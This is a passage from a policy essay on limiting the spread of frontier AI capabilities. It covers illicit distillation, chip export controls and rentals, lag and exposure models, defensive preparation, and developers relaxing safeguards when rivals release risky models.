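Anthropic asked for a different kind of restriction in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that the company described distillation as a way for China to match the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Its head of policy urged Congress to respond with export controls on chips, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. But Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told Osmonbekov that sending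 questions to a model is not exporting it. Chip controls therefore can't stop the copying, though they can limit what a distiller does with the answers, because training a model on them takes chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his wider position in an essay that Anthropic published on 27 July, after reports that American officials might ban Chinese open-weight models. He opposes such a ban because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a risk that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. Cyberattacks and biological attacks worry him less, but still seriously. He wants the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable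 models, open or closed.

In Toner's terms, Amodei's chip policy mostly targets the frontier, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to control a fixed capability. Toner's objection to nonproliferation therefore applies much more to their plan than to Amodei's.

Amodei was answering Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July with more than 200 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that did not sign. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers.

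The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Both oppose a ban, and both would use targeted legal measures against illicit distillation. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Because a published model can't be recalled, waiting for demonstrated harm means acting too late for the model that caused it. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, and so would have to include China. He thinks China may agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

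In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article for the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) says governments should abandon export controls that fail. He points out that blacklisting a Chinese developer restricts what American firms may supply to it, but doesn't stop an American from downloading its model. He would put the responsibility on companies that sell access to models, because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. He argues that restricting open models instead shields these companies from the consequences of their own weak security.

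Anthropic's reported success against distillers in October supports Stout's view of what companies can do. They may be less willing to act, since strict checks also turn away customers. In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and called the companies' results so far mixed. No company can monitor a model that runs on an attacker's own machine. To counter that threat, Stout relies on spreading defensive tools, many of them built on open models.

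Toner would keep some delay in the worldwide spread of AI, as long as people use it to prepare. One could go further and plan as if American restrictions won't slow that spread at all. A hospital's risk from a cyberattack depends on what the attacker's model can do. An American company's better model helps the hospital only if someone uses it to repair the hospital's software. On this view, giving defenders broad access matters more than protecting the American lead.

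### What a shortage of chips prevents

Chip controls are the main attempt to withhold a complement of knowledge that has already spread. Researchers in many countries know roughly how to train a leading model, but they can't do it without a great many chips. If a training run needs $C$ arithmetic operations and each of $n$ chips does $r$ useful operations a second, the run takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r}$$

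seconds. Nvidia's H200, which the United States has allowed some Chinese companies to buy, might manage about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training, or 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The table shows how long training would take at that speed for a model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese models up to October 2026, and for one five times as large.

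| H200 chips | $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 58 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 29 days |

These times leave out the failed runs and experiments that come before the final training run, which also need computing power. A company with 750 chips cannot compete at the frontier, and one with 10,000 would struggle to.

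Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten can hold the model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers can run it. A company with 750 chips could run more than 40 copies at once. Smaller models need only one chip. A criminal group could rent enough chips by the hour.

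Chip controls therefore do little against a group that wants to use a model someone has already published. They can help indirectly, as Amodei says, by slowing the training of the next Chinese model, so that attackers wait longer to download it. They can also limit how widely a state uses a model, because running a million copies takes many chips even if running one does not.

### Licensed sales, rented chips and smuggling

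The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, now two generations behind its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on exports to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

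Nvidia's H200 sales to China started slowly. In late February a Commerce Department official said Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. But in the three months to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips.

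| Chips for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export | 3.4 million |
| The US government approved | nearly 880,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing's permission | about 600,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained | about 10,000 each |

The first two figures come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, which reports licensing data that a House committee released in November. Tencent got permission to buy all 150,000 chips it wanted, but Alibaba got permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. The other two are from Reuters, as cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which attributes Beijing's reluctance to a desire to depend less on American technology. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips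 to China, but gave no reason.

Beijing, then, was blocking hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had been willing to export. As long as that continues, a tighter American limit on the H200 adds nothing to $d_i$ in the formula for the value of a delay. The American ban on Nvidia's newer chips could still matter, because Beijing might make an exception for a much better product.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after American controls tightened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, now claims that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, which many of the companies involved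 will not have expected.

A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November, makes the restriction explicit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. An H200 counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit is around 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for American-owned companies. It formally repeals the unenforced January 2025 rule on exporting model weights.

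The limit suits a policy aimed at frontier models, because 750 chips are plenty for running models but too few for training a leading one. It applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share work, so a company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would help it run models more than train one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't have its full effect before mid-February 2027.

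Rented chips may be far more important to Chinese developers than licensed purchases. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the rate of Nvidia's best quarter, licensed sales would total less than $10 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the forecast may include sales to other customers in the five countries. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other buyers are waiting for the same chips, but China has threatened unspecified countermeasures.

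Smuggling is harder to measure because figures exist only for the cases that are discovered. Fortune puts one smuggling scandal at $2.5 billion, about the same as Nvidia's licensed sales in its best quarter. The government also alleges that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to develop K3. Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, although a government committee had judged the company a security risk.

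China also makes its own chips. Stout thinks they may be a generation behind but are catching up, and that plentiful electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. Amodei emphasises that China can't produce many. Both may be right, in which case the size of the shortage matters more than the quality of each chip.

### Do chip controls lengthen the lag?

Suppose a follower has $1/k$ of the leader's computing power and equally good methods, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, as they did on average from 2012 to 2023. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

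$$L = 8 \log_2 k$$

months. With half the computing power it is eight months behind, and with a quarter it is 16. On this simple account, chip controls should be very effective, because halving a rival's supply adds eight months to the lag.

Recent models don't fit the formula. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index about half a year later, using roughly an eleventh of the operations. The formula predicts a lag of 28 months, or 14 if methods now improve twice as fast. The operation count for GPT-5 is a speculative estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to explain the difference.

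Chinese developers have evidently found ways to make up for a shortage of chips. Amodei credits distillation, which he says lets them build much better models than their chips would normally allow. Others credit the developers' own improvements in training. If Amodei is right, chip controls will lengthen the lag much more once closed developers can stop distillation, which is why he wants both. If the Chinese developers have relied mostly on better training methods, stopping distillation will do less to make chip controls more effective.

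The short lag of 2026 does not prove that chip controls are useless. Chinese companies were renting, buying or smuggling chips throughout, so nobody has yet seen what tightly enforced controls would do. The lag might also have been even shorter without any controls. The November rule should provide better evidence. The forecast in Tom's Hardware of a nine-month lag partly depends on such measures working.

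Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen of an older export control, the 2007 "China Rule". The rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. More patents don't show that they caught up, and advanced chips may be harder to replace than the goods controlled in 2007. Still, the study is a good reason to expect the benefit of a chip control to shrink over time. Stout grants that export controls can buy time, and he recommends that governments monitor physical infrastructure, which is similar to keeping track of chips.

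### Preparing defences

Toner would use the time for more than repairing software. She wants governments to teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major one. She would reward companies for building defensive tools on the newest models, so that these reach widely used software before attackers have equally good models. Against biological threats, she suggests better detection of outbreaks, antiviral drugs that work on many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly expand production.

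In software, the shortage is now in the capacity to fix flaws. Yet less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's original funding for Project Glasswing was for the open-source maintainers who had to fix them. The rest was free use of its model, which costs Anthropic less to provide than the list price. OpenAI later promised much more, $1 billion, for those who protect critical infrastructure, though the value of that promise will depend on how much of the money pays for staff and new equipment rather than access to models.

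Government support has been uneven. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws, then released them as open source, so small firms can use them without joining a restricted programme. But the government has proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency, nearly seven times the amount Anthropic set aside for Glasswing at its launch. That cut fits poorly with a policy of restricting models to give defenders time.

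Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is before making anything. A cheaper or better AI model doesn't remove the need to obtain the physical DNA, so screening loses less of its value as models spread than restrictions on AI do. But it works only if nearly every supplier takes part. If 95 of 100 suppliers screen their orders, someone who knows which five don't can still buy from them. The screening rules that Toner gives as an example were part of President Biden's 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Suppliers can still screen voluntarily, but the ones that choose not to are those a dangerous buyer would use.

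### Longer delay or faster defence?

Suppose that defenders steadily reduce the share of systems exposed to a new kind of attack, halving it every $h$ months. If attackers get the capability after $t$ months, the share still exposed is

$$E = 2^{-t/h}$$

The table uses invented numbers for $h$.

| Defenders halve exposure every | Still exposed after a 4-month delay | Still exposed after a 6-month delay |
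|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 13% |
| 3 months | 40% | 25% |
| 12 months | 79% | 71% |

If defenders halve exposure every three months, extending the delay from four months to six cuts the exposed share from 40 to 25 per cent. Halving exposure every two months instead reaches 25 per cent within the original four months. Faster work also protects people from attackers who already have the capability, which a longer delay can't do.

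A restriction can also slow the defenders it is meant to help. Suppose the two extra months of delay come from a stricter access programme that shuts out many defenders, so that exposure halves only every four and a half months. When the delay ends after six months, 40 per cent of systems are still exposed, the same share as after a four-month delay with wider access.

Slow patching limits both approaches. Suppose a fifth of systems can never be patched, perhaps because the maker has gone out of business or the machine has to run without interruption, and the number of other systems still unpatched halves every three months. Then 52 per cent of all systems are still exposed after four months and 40 per cent after six, and no delay brings the figure below 20 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that this is a serious weakness of relying on repairs, but it is also a weakness of any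 restriction that only buys time. Operators would have to replace the machines that can't be patched or disconnect them from the internet.

The last row of the table, where exposure halves once a year, is closer to biology. Amodei thinks that defending against an engineered virus would take several years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. At the table's rate, exposure takes two years to fall to 25 per cent, so a lag of four to six months barely helps. Defenders would have to start long before a dangerous model exists. With an 18-month head start, a six-month delay would be enough to reach 25 per cent. Toner thought in 2025 that the time to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to do this.

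The case for restricting model weights is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity if the restriction can last for years, but weaker if it can last only for months. That makes it more important to control things that remain scarce, such as synthetic DNA and the unpublished data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to protect.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies can also shorten the delay by relaxing their own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

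In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Both companies have a reasonable argument. If a rival already offers the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards, attackers can use the rival's instead, and strict safeguards mostly inconvenience honest customers. A careful company that stops work alone may also lose the market to a less careful one. But each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one a reason to do the same.

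OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this process but does not prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies block 95, 90, 85, 80 and 50 per cent of dangerous requests. If the first four adopt OpenAI's rule and weaken their safeguards as far as it allows, they can all fall to 51 per cent. An attacker who tries every service gains little, because they would have found the weakest one anyway. But an attacker who picks one service at random now succeeds 49 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent.

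Requiring a company to pause only if it has a significant lead fails in a different way. If three companies are within two months of each other, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even though all three might prefer to stop if the others did. A joint pause would be most useful in this situation, because no company could gain much time by stopping alone.

A rule that binds every company would remove the excuse, which is a good argument for Amodei's mandatory tests. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can now publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, and that outsiders can't verify whether companies follow their own policies. They want how open a model may be to depend on how safe it has been shown to be.

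Until such a rule exists, companies could at least narrow the exception. A rival's weak safeguards on a closed service are a poor reason for a company to relax its own, because the rival can tighten them quickly, especially if customers or regulators complain. Published weights are a stronger reason because they can't be recalled. Even then, someone outside the company should confirm that the published model is as good as the company's own at the dangerous task. A company that trusted general benchmarks in July 2026 might have decided that Kimi K3 was close enough to its own model, although K3 was far weaker at writing exploits.
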